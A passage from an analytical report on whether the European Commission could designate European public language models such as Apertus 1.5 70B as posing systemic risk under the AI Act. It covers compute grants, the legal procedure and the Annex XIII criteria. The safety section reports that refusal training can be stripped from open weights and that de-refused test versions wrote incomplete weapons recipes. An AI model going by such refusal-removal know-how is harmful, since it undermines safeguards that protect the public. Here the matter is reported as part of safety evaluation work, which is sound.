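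Producing training data also takes computing time. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) describes a joint project with EuroLLM that has a separate grant of 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo to create synthetic training text in European languages. At the speed in the table, those hours amount to up to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Prelude. The actual figure is probably lower, because generating text usually keeps chips less busy than training does. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the EuroHPC programme, lists a follow-up project whose applicants report that their synthetic data can cut the compute needed to match a baseline by 75 per cent. If that holds for larger models, using computing time to produce data could improve the final model more than using the same time for a longer training run.

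Whether those hours count under the AI Act depends on whether the data is published. Prelude's training mix includes MultiSynt text. The consortium has released the data for the main training phase but is still preparing the data for the last one, so any synthetic text in that phase could count until it is published. Even if all 3 million hours counted towards Prelude, its training compute would reach only 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

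The December grant has to cover similar work. Its main purpose, according to OpenEuroLLM, is "preparation for the coming flagship models", with experiments on smaller models to guide the design of the larger ones. Post-training will also have to come out of the same 10 million hours unless the consortium wins more. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) lists long inputs, chat, reasoning and the use of external functions among the abilities its team wants to add. Failed jobs and restarts will use some hours too, as they did in Barcelona and Lugano.

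### EuroLLM's grant on JUPITER

EuroLLM has a smaller grant, but all of it is on fast chips. Its 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER are worth

(2 × 10^6) × (1.12 × 10^18) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

at the Apertus speed, about four times the compute of EuroLLM-22B. This is more than half of what the whole OpenEuroLLM grant would be worth if it were all on LUMI.

The University of Edinburgh says the hours are meant for adding speech, images and video. If the team did that by continuing to train EuroLLM-22B, the 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP already used to train it would also count. If every hour went into that model, the total would be 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 28 per cent of the threshold. With a quarter of the hours, it would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

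### More hours, or older weights

More computing time could still change the outlook. In March 2026 Jan Hajič, the coordinator, named securing more compute for the final models as a significant remaining challenge, and OpenEuroLLM stated that the consortium would need to supplement its EuroHPC grant. A second grant of the same size, mostly on JUPITER, would let the consortium do a training run of 10^25 FLOP without giving up the experiments.

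Newer machines will also do more computation per hour. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, will have about ten times LUMI's AI performance, according to *Česko získá přístup k jednomu z nejvýkonnějších evropských superpočítačů pro umělou inteligenci* (2026), an announcement by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. But LUMI-AI is due to start in the second half of 2027, according to Týden.cz's *Čeští vědci a firmy budou mít přístup k jednomu z nejvýkonnějších AI* (2026), and OpenEuroLLM has to deliver its final models by the end of January 2028. A three-month training run would barely fit, and new supercomputers seldom run smoothly at first.

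OpenEuroLLM could also start from another developer's weights, because the compute used to train them counts toward the threshold. Apertus 1.5 70B would reach the threshold with another 2.15 × 10^24 FLOP of training, or about 1.9 million GPU-hours on JUPITER. In theory, even EuroLLM's grant would be enough.

OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude from scratch, with its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If it does the same with the 32-billion-parameter model, it will not pass the threshold by building on an existing model. That could happen with Poro, an older model family that the consortium also plans to update. If the developers built a new version of Poro on Llama 3.1 405B, it would be above the threshold from the start, however few computing hours they added.

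## How can the Commission designate a model below the threshold?

The European Commission can place a general-purpose AI model in the systemic-risk tier by individual decision, however little compute its developer used to train it. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the model to have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in Article 51(1)(a), which covers models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII when judging whether a model meets this requirement.

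In principle, a model that matches the most advanced ones belongs in the systemic-risk tier even if the Commission has not designated it. In practice, according to the FAQ on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission or take on the extra duties unless the Commission has designated the model. Designation is therefore the only likely way for a public model below the threshold to enter the systemic-risk tier.

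Article 52 gives the Commission two powers to designate a model. Article 52(1) applies when a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't. Article 52(4), which is based on Annex XIII, does not require any failure by the provider. Under the guidelines, the duties of a provider that failed to notify apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may also fine the provider. After a designation under Article 52(4), the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, so a public project below the threshold can't be in breach of them before then.

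The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold under Annex XIII. If it accepts that such a model is not capable enough to be classified as a systemic risk, it may still designate the model later, for instance because of its reach.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models that are on the EU market. According to the FAQ, the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Most of the public projects could hardly rely on that exemption, because they want companies and authorities to use their models.

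### The seven criteria

This table follows the wording in Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a copy of the official text. The annex doesn't specify what evidence the Commission should use, so the last column is an inference from the criteria.

| Point | Criterion | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Published weights or technical documentation |
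| (b) | Quality or size of the data set | Token counts, training summary, comparisons of data sets on small models |
| (c) | Training compute | An estimate in FLOP, or cost, duration and energy use combined |
| (d) | Input and output modalities | The model itself and its documentation |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Test results, including tests of autonomy and tool use |
| (f) | Reach in the internal market | Accounts of businesses in the EU, presumption at 10,000 |
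| (g) | Number of registered end-users | User accounts |

Point (a) sets no threshold for the number of parameters. It also does not specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones, and the two counts can differ tenfold. Even for dense models, the parameter count is weak evidence, since GPT-SW3 and ALIA-40B both have about 40 billion parameters but ALIA-40B took 27 times as much compute to train.

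Point (b) of the annex gives tokens as an example of a measure but doesn't specify whether repeated tokens count. For ALIA-40B, the count could be 2.68 trillion, the size of its second pretraining mixture, or 9.83 trillion, the number of tokens it was trained on. Tokens measure only size. The annex gives no measure of quality, although the phrase "quality or size" means that a small but excellent data set could support designation.

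Point (c) has no lower limit, so the Commission may consider a model's training compute whether it is 79 or 101 per cent of the threshold. The permitted substitutes for a FLOP figure are much less reliable. Training time alone could not show whether ALIA-40B stayed below the threshold, and cost is a poor guide to the compute used by a project that receives its computing time as a grant.

The first three criteria also overlap, since the training compute of a dense model follows from its parameters and training tokens. High values on all three are therefore not three independent reasons for concern.

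Point (d) covers text, images and combinations of them, as well as specific types of input and output such as biological sequences. A fairly small model that designs proteins could therefore attract the Commission's attention when a larger chatbot would not. The criterion also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality, but Article 51 sets a single threshold of 10^25 FLOP for all modalities. The Commission has no modality-specific thresholds to apply until it sets them.

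Point (e) comes closest to the legal test because it concerns what the model can do. It covers the number of tasks the model can perform without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. The annex specifies no benchmark or score. "Scalability" could mean that the model improves when users give it more computing time, or that users can run many copies of it.

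### Who is a registered user?

Points (f) and (g) are easiest to apply to a commercial model that customers use through an account. The provider knows how many accounts it has, and can usually tell which belong to businesses in the EU. If there are 10,000 such business accounts, the law presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach. Point (g) sets no threshold and, unlike the presumption in point (f), isn't limited to users in the EU.

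Anyone can download an open model without registering with its developer. Download counts are a poor substitute for counts of registered users, because automated systems may fetch the same files hundreds of times, while a single company may download them once and serve thousands of customers. A more careful developer could require people to log in and accept conditions first, but the resulting list of users would give it more recorded users than a developer who publishes the same weights without conditions.

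The annex also does not specify with whom the user must register. If only the developer's own accounts count, a model that half of Europe's companies depend on could have no registered business users. If an account on a website that offers the model for download is enough, almost every open model on a popular site would pass 10,000 on the day of its release. Neither result is sensible. A reasonable compromise would be to count customers of hosting companies that run the model for them, since those customers have registered and use the model, but the developer may not know how many there are.

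"Business user" is also undefined. Ministries, schools and universities are likely users of a public language model, but it is unclear whether any of them counts as a business user.

The presumption is only one way to satisfy point (f), which makes the missing definitions less important. Without it, the Commission has to prove that a model has a high impact on the market, and it can use surveys, public contracts or the number of products built on the model as evidence. Recital 111 also refers to the number of business and end users without the word "registered".

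The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses a clearer measure. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, a measure of use rather than registration (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). The Commission could introduce a similar measure for AI models, since Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act.

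### "Capabilities or an impact"

The main dispute is whether reach alone can justify designation. Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in Article 51(1)(a), but Article 51(1)(a) mentions only capabilities, so it is unclear what an "equivalent" impact would be. In its FAQ, the Commission compares a model's capabilities or impact with those of the most advanced models. On this reading, a model with modest capabilities could qualify if its impact on the EU were as large as theirs.

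The word "or" supports this reading, as does recital 111, under which a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Points (f) and (g) of the annex are also consistent with it, since they concern only reach.

Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. They develop the argument mainly for Article 51(1)(a). They reason that if capability alone were enough, the law would cover one of the most advanced models even if its safeguards were nearly perfect and it posed no systemic risk. They conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification under Article 51. The risk must also be significant, specific to those capabilities, and able to spread at scale along the value chain.

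Reach can help to show that a risk is significant and able to spread, but it can't show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. How difficult that is depends on the meaning of "specific", for which Hacker and colleagues examine three possibilities:

- The *category* of risk must be new with the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can already assist with disinformation or cyberattacks.
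- The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if those models made an attack much more likely or more harmful than older ones do.
- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Writing text is one of these, so widespread false information could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open law but consider the reading based on the level of risk correct, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as distinguishing the most advanced models. Under this reading, a popular but mediocre model would not be designated, because its risks would be much the same as those of other mediocre models, and a risk common to all of them would not be systemic however much harm it did. They regard this as a defect in the Act, since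 less advanced image models have already enabled sexualised abuse on a large scale.

Both readings have problems. If reach alone is enough, it is hard to explain why the European Commission's text of Article 52(4) refers to designating a model "as presenting systemic risks", or why the reassessment under Article 52(5) is about whether it still presents them. But if high-impact capabilities are always necessary, the words "or an impact" are almost redundant, because a model with those capabilities already satisfies Article 51(1)(a). The example of near-perfect safeguards also conflicts with the Commission's guidelines, under which mitigations are not a reason to leave a model out of the tier.

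The most convincing reading lies between them. A large impact can make up for capabilities below the level of the best models, but the Commission must still identify a serious risk at Union level that arises from what the model can do. Under this reading, 10,000 business users would be a reason to examine a model but not enough to designate it. This reading is also safer for the Commission, because a decision based on user numbers alone would invite a court challenge.

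Two hypothetical models illustrate how the readings differ. The first took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, has a few hundred users and finds security flaws in software almost as well as the best models. The Commission could probably designate it under every reading except the one that requires an entirely new category of risk. The second took 10^24 FLOP to train, performs about as well as dozens of similar models and has 12,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could already designate it if reach is enough, but not under Hacker and colleagues' reading. Under the intermediate reading, the Commission would first have to show a particular danger, such as the same discriminatory error in thousands of recruitment tools.

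It is also unclear which models a designated model should be compared with. Under recital 111, it should have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold". This suggests a comparison with models just above 10^25 FLOP, which are by now far from the best. Article 51 instead refers to high-impact capabilities, a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, so the stricter comparison with the most advanced models should prevail, at least where the Commission relies on capabilities.

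### Can one criterion decide?

The Commission must take all seven criteria into account, so a decision that examined only one would be unlawful. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment", and the Act does not weight the criteria or require a minimum number of them to point towards designation. One criterion may therefore outweigh the others once the Commission has considered them all.

The Commission has singled out a model's autonomy and tool use, both part of point (e), as factors that "can be decisive" in its designation. The statement comes from the FAQ's answer on AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, so this isn't a settled rule. Still, a provider can't rely on low figures for parameters, data and compute to avoid designation if its model works well as an agent.

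This criterion is awkward to apply to open models, because much of an agent's autonomy comes from the software around the model. The same weights may only answer questions in one product but search the web, run programs and send messages in another. The annex refers to the tools a model "has access to", but the developer of a downloadable model doesn't control which tools others connect to it. The Commission would have to decide whether to test the model as released or with the best agent software available, and the results could be very different.

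### From first suspicion to decision

The table shows the steps the Commission may take and their legal time limits. Not every case needs every step.

| Step | Legal basis | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert, or start on the Commission's own initiative | Articles 52(4) and 90 | none |
| Request for information | Article 91 | set by the Commission |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | set by the Commission for access |
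| Hearing of the provider | Article 94 | at least 10 working days |
| Designation | Article 52(4) | none |
| Publication on a list | Article 52(6) | none |
| Request for reassessment | Article 52(5) | at the earliest six months after designation |
| Action before the EU courts | Article 263 of the EU's founding treaty on its functioning | two months |

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission had appointed the panel's members by the start of June, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Commission's web page on the panel lists 60 members, mostly academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's procedural rules, requires a simple majority of all members to issue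 an alert, so at least 31 of the 60 must agree. The panel can later correct or withdraw an alert.

Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a trigger for designation, while Article 51(1)(b) refers to qualified alerts in general. The inconsistency probably has no practical effect, since the Commission may also act on its own initiative and could do so in response to any alert.

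The panel's alert must give the facts, the reasons for the alert and a contact point for the provider. *Recital 163*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes investigations as a possible result of an alert. Under Article 90, the Commission may use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter" once it has informed the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, but it isn't obliged to investigate.

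The Commission may find it easier to collect evidence after an alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may demand the documentation that providers must prepare, or other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Open-source providers are exempt from preparing most of this documentation if their model isn't classified as having systemic risk. Such a provider may also be complying with the Act, in which case the Commission needs another justification for requesting more information. Article 90 provides that justification after an alert. Without an alert, the Commission could argue that it can't assess compliance until it knows whether the model has systemic risk, which is plausible but less certain.

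The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but can't demand it directly. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

The Commission's power to test models has a similar gap. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Read literally, the second purpose covers only models already classified as having systemic risk, although the Commission may need the evaluation to decide whether a model should be classified that way. But Article 92 mentions qualified alerts as a typical reason for such an evaluation, and an alert can concern any general-purpose model. The legislators therefore probably meant to include models that are only suspected of posing systemic risk.

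If Article 92 applies, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to access source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, up to everything that the provider's own employees can use. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider can't see what the evaluators are doing. It may appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, and the provider may object if it doubts their independence. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

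The Commission hardly needs these powers for a model with published weights, because it can download and test the model without asking the provider. It would still need information about users, unpublished training data and compute, and the provider may not have the information about users.

The Commission has options other than designation after an evaluation. If the results raise serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request mitigation measures. It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article doesn't expressly require designation first. However, the Commission can make a provider's voluntary commitments binding, and so close the case, only for models with systemic risk.

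### Hearing, reassessment and the courts

The Commission must hear the provider before it designates a model. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) refers to Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on product checks, for the procedure. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision, give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, and explain what legal remedies are available. In urgent cases it may decide first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

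Ten working days is short for a consortium of twenty universities and companies that has to agree on a common answer. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer, and detailed rules govern its access to the Commission's file. Those rules do not cover designations. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees access to one's own file in general, and the Commission promises in its guidelines to send a draft decision in advance to providers whose arguments against the 10^25 presumption it intends to reject. Giving less to a provider below the threshold would be difficult to justify.

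Once the Commission designates a model, the duties start without a transition period. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to carry out the reassessment. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

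The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. One such reason is that the most advanced models have improved while the designated model has stayed the same. Hacker and colleagues criticise this effect as a "moving target problem", because a model can leave the upper tier even though its risks and use have not changed. This argument is the most promising one for a provider that wants to leave the tier, but it is weaker if the Commission based the designation on reach, since the number of users may have grown.

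Articles 52 and 90 to 94 contain no rules on court review, so the general treaty rule applies. The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges check the Commission's competence, procedure, facts and reasoning, but usually leave it some discretion in complex technical assessments. Bringing an action doesn't suspend the designation, so the provider must carry out its duties in the meantime unless the court orders a suspension.

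A provider that considers the original decision wrong can't rely on reassessment, because a mistake in that decision doesn't count as a new reason. Waiting is also risky, because the two months for going to court will have passed before the provider may file its first request.

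## How do the public models fare on the Annex XIII criteria?

Apertus 1.5 70B has the strongest case for designation among the public models, though it is a weak one. The model is large, and its training compute was 79 per cent of the threshold. In most tests, however, it does worse than some open models less than half its size. People have downloaded Apertus millions of times, but its publicly named users are mostly Swiss and its known deployments number in the dozens. The law presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

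### Size and data

Apertus does best on the first three criteria. The 70B model has about 71.7 billion parameters. That is 1.1 billion more than version 1.0, because Xu and colleagues added about 135,000 vocabulary entries, nearly all for images and sound. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, a model card that covers both sizes, reports that the 70B version was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens.

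Data quality, the other half of point (b), is harder to judge. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that the team uses small classifiers to pick roughly the best third of its raw data. But the team limits itself to openly available data and respects website owners' opt-outs, even retroactively. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, says that doing without some data affects performance. Training on seventeen trillion tokens is therefore weaker evidence of capability for Apertus than it would be for a developer that can license whatever data it needs.

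### Test results

The percentage scores in this table come from Xu and colleagues. They switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

| Test | Subject | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM-22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 76.5 | 69.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder general knowledge | 56.4 | 49.1 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
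| GPQA | graduate-level science | 32.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 64.0 | 43.2 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval | programming | 70.3 | 51.6 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 87.8 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Global-MMLU | general knowledge in 15 languages | 66.5 | 58.2 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |

The last three are open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, meaning the developers publish the weights but not the full training data. Llama 3.3 70B dates from December 2024, 19 months before Apertus 1.5, but scores higher on 17 of the 19 tests in the full comparison. Gemma 4 31B also scores higher than Apertus on 17 tests, with less than half as many parameters. The restrictions on training data can explain only part of this gap, because OLMo 3.1 32B, an American model whose data and code are also public, scores higher than Apertus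 on 12 tests and lower on six.

Apertus does especially poorly on GPQA, scoring 32.1 per cent when guessing among the four possible answers to each question would give 25. Thinking mode doesn't improve that score (30.1), although it raises the MATH-500 score to 73.6. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Apertus solves 27.9 per cent with thinking switched on, against 80.0 per cent for the thinking version of OLMo 3.1 32B.

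Scores also depend on how the testers mark the answers. *EuroLLM-22B* reports a score of 54.5 per cent for its model on MATH-500, 11 points higher than Xu and colleagues do. The EuroLLM team had other language models judge the answers, because software that extracts the final answer can miss one in an unexpected format. Llama 3.3 70B gets about 75 per cent either way, but Apertus 1.0 70B gets 42.3 in the EuroLLM team's tests and 34.4 in its own developers' tests. Apertus 1.5 may therefore be somewhat better at mathematics than the table suggests. Another eight points would bring it close to Llama 3.3 but still leave it more than 20 behind Gemma 4. To rely on such scores, the Commission would have to test all the models in the same way.

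### Distance from the frontier

The comparison by Xu and colleagues includes no proprietary models, so the gap between Apertus and the best models of late 2026 has to be inferred. Gemma 4 31B beats Apertus by 40 points on GPQA, and Jaggi puts open-weight models a few months behind the commercial frontier, so Apertus's gap to that frontier is presumably even larger.

Opper, which sells access to the model, lists independent test scores in *Apertus 70B*, apparently for version 1.0. The model scored 6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and 27 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the harder GPQA questions. It scored zero on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of demanding command-line tasks. The GPQA Diamond score is close to what guessing would produce, so it and the zero are informative even without a frontier model's scores for comparison.

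Estimates of the time lag differ widely. Jaggi says that fully open models are a few months behind open-weight ones. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was already about two years behind the best US models when it came out. The test results fit Magnolfi's estimate better, because a model only months behind the open-weight field would not score below Llama 3.3 on nearly every test. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, says that the project's purpose is not to compete with private companies' frontier models.

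Translation is the main exception. Xu and colleagues had several models translate German into Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form of Romansh, and measured how closely the results matched a reference translation. The small Apertus 1.5 8B scored 65.7 out of 100 and Gemma 4 31B only 49.3. The 8B model also beat Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on a set of exceptionally hard translations, though it scored just 1.32 per cent and the 70B model scored half that. An Apertus model may match or exceed much stronger models in this one skill, but being good at Romansh seems unlikely to cause a systemic risk.

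### Tools and autonomy

In function calling, a language model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a search query, which the surrounding software then carries out. Xu and colleagues measured this with the single-turn part of BFCL v3, a test in which the model is given a list of functions and must write the right request, or none if no function fits. Apertus 1.5 70B scored 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 58.0 for its predecessor, Apertus 1.0. Most of the improvement over Apertus 1.0 is in tasks that need several requests at once. On the basic version of these, the score rose from 24.0 to 87.5 per cent.

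On this measure Apertus does about as well as other open models, and this result is the strongest evidence for designation under point (e). But a single-turn test ends once the model has written its request, so it doesn't show whether the model can interpret the response, notice a mistake and choose the next step, all of which an agent needs to do.

Xu and colleagues state that they did not design the release's post-training for agentic use. They left function calling out of reinforcement learning, so the models learned it only from worked examples. They also did not test tool use over several turns. Tool use does not work together with thinking mode, and the models made no function calls when forced to think first.

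Outside evidence supports this. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that Apertus has made considerable progress with agentic tasks but does not yet match other open-weight models. Opper lists a score of 13 per cent for Apertus on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the model plays a customer-service agent for a telephone company, though this is again apparently for the older version.

Other developers can improve on this result because the weights and training recipes are public. Configuration changes can also help. Before the release, the company OnPrem.ai found that the 70B model sometimes kept generating text after completing a tool request and invented the tool's reply. The team fixed this by correcting a configuration file. Other software or further training could therefore produce a better result, but the Commission would need to demonstrate it.

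### Dangerous knowledge

The WMDP test consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Apertus 1.5 70B answers 56.7 per cent correctly, compared with 57.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 54.9 per cent for Apertus 1.0 70B. By this measure, Apertus adds little to what anyone could already get from a free two-year-old model.

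Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous procedure, so a high score on the test doesn't prove that a model would be useful to an attacker. A low score doesn't prove that it is harmless either. In the same team's tests, Qwen3.5 9B scored 63.7 per cent before post-training and 45.8 per cent afterwards. The model probably did not lose that much knowledge, and its developers may have only changed how it responds to such questions. Scores also rise with general knowledge, so Xu and colleagues did not try to lower theirs.

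The team also tested the models by hand. Anyone can remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the team made and tested versions without it. These versions wrote realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none of the recipes examined was complete enough to follow at home or went beyond what is on the web. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, an outside security firm, found the models of limited use for cyberattacks and much less capable in this area than other common open-weight models. The tested models also didn't follow required formats reliably enough for automated attacks.

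The manual weapons test assumed an attacker working at home, so it left out the production of biological and nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues consider tests for these weapons important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized open model. That is a reasonable priority, but the argument is slightly circular because the team used the model's presumed weakness to justify not testing for one of the gravest risks. The Commission therefore could not treat this evaluation as complete.

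Apertus 1.5 70B has modest safeguards. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that includes attempts to trick the model, it complied 29.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.6 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B. Xu and colleagues conclude that limited capability, more than training to refuse, is the main defence against misuse of Apertus. This is an argument against designating version 1.5, but the argument will weaken with each improvement in capability.

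### Images and sound

Apertus 1.5 accepts images and audio but still outputs only text. To have it analyse a video, users have to extract single frames.

Apertus 1.5 70B is mostly no better than the 8B version on image tasks, and both trail Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open-weight model built for such tasks. The 70B model scores 82.6 per cent on questions about scanned documents and 44.2 per cent on university-level questions with pictures, compared with 95.7 and 53.9 per cent for Qwen3-VL 8B.

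The audio results are more mixed. Apertus 1.5 70B gets 6.2 per cent of the words wrong in clear English recordings, compared with 1.3 per cent for the specialised model Kimi-Audio. In Ukrainian, Apertus gets 31.4 per cent wrong, which is poor but better than any of the three audio models in the comparison. It sorts human sounds such as coughs into six classes correctly 5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

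Point (d) of the annex therefore applies to Apertus in a way it did not a year ago. But the new inputs are common ones, and the model handles them less well than small specialised competitors do. They also don't include the biological sequences the annex mentions.

### Reach

By September 2026, Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face, according to Swissinfo. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative models. To reach 10,000 registered business users, 70 deployments would have to average 143 EU businesses each. A large hosting company could conceivably have that many, but an office that runs the model for its own staff could not.

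The publicly named users are mostly of the second kind:

- The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents between languages such as Italian, German, Romanian and Ukrainian, as described in EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026).
- Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to EPFL.
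- The Swiss Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich are running pilots, Jaggi told ti&m.
- The University of Göttingen, which Jaggi also named, is the only one of these users in the EU.

Hosted services are the most likely source of larger user numbers. Swisscom (2025) was among the first to deploy Apertus, on its own Swiss platform. According to the Zurich digital agency Liip, the hosting company Infomaniak offers version 1.5. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre is launching a service for its own users. The official international provider is Public AI, whose *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced more than 115,000 GPU-hours for the first release. That is enough to run about 13 chips for a year, or three copies of the 70B model if each copy needs four chips. A few copies can serve many occasional users, but this is a small operation by commercial standards.

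Registration is a poor measure of how much these services are used. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, people can chat with the 8B version without logging in, so they would not count as registered users. Anyone who downloads version 1.5 from Hugging Face must log in and share an email address and username with the developers, but these details seldom show whether the person represents a business or where that business is based.

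Most of the four million downloads can't have been of version 1.5. In late July, shortly after the release, the 8B model's page showed 2,443 downloads for the previous month. The Swiss AI Initiative lists about 8,200 for the 70B model, probably also a monthly figure. Downloads of the earlier version could still matter if the Commission considers both versions to be one model, as its approach to later training would allow.

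Customers also seem able to replace Apertus easily, which weakens the argument that it has a high impact on the market. Ticino's translation tool previously ran on Mixtral, a model from France's Mistral AI, and the canton switched partly because Apertus is more open, according to EPFL. Liip can swap the model behind ZüriCityGPT without changing anything else. The main version of this service, which answers questions about the city of Zurich, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and Apertus runs only in a parallel open-source version. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September.

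### EuroLLM, ALIA and OpenEuroLLM

EuroLLM-22B is much smaller than Apertus 1.5 70B and trails it on nearly all the tests that Xu and colleagues ran. Translation is again the exception. From English into Estonian, EuroLLM-22B scored 60.9 for similarity to a reference translation, against 49.3 for Gemma 4 31B. In its developers' tests in the official EU languages, EuroLLM-22B was level with the older Gemma 3 27B on translation but far behind Qwen3 30B on general knowledge, at 46.8 against 73.1 per cent.

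EuroLLM-9B was the only EuroLLM model in the function-calling test. It scored 31.1 per cent and failed almost completely when it had to make several requests at once. On WMDP, EuroLLM-22B scored 52.5 per cent before post-training, slightly below the 55.9 per cent for Apertus 1.5 70B at the same stage.

ALIA-40B is second to Apertus in parameters and training compute, but it works only with text. Neither the Apertus team nor the EuroLLM team included it in their comparison tables, so its scores can't be compared directly with theirs. Its post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that raised Apertus 1.5 70B from 38.3 to 49.7 per cent on a test of planning, so ALIA-40B is unlikely to be a better agent than Apertus.

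OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B is smaller still. Until its instruction-following version appears, it is mainly useful to developers who want to train it further, and it has had no time to build a large user base. GPT-SW3 probably doesn't need an assessment under Annex XIII, because its training compute is below the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

The Commission would have the same problem establishing the reach of any of these models as it would with Apertus, and would have to ask the companies that host them.

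### Criterion by criterion

This table covers Apertus 1.5 70B. The test results under point (e) deserve the most weight.

| Criterion | Evidence | Points towards designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 71.7 billion, more than twice as many as Gemma 4 31B | somewhat |
| (b) Data | 17 trillion tokens, all from openly available data | somewhat, for size more than quality |
| (c) Training compute | 79 per cent of the threshold | yes, the strongest point |
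| (d) Modalities | text, images and audio as input, only text as output | slightly |
| (e) General capabilities | behind Llama 3.3 70B on 17 of 19 tests, near guessing on GPQA | no |
| (e) Autonomy and tools | 70.1 per cent on single-turn function calling, no design for agentic use | no |
| (e) Dangerous knowledge | 56.7 per cent on WMDP, little practical help in manual tests, biological weapons production left out | no, but the evidence is incomplete |
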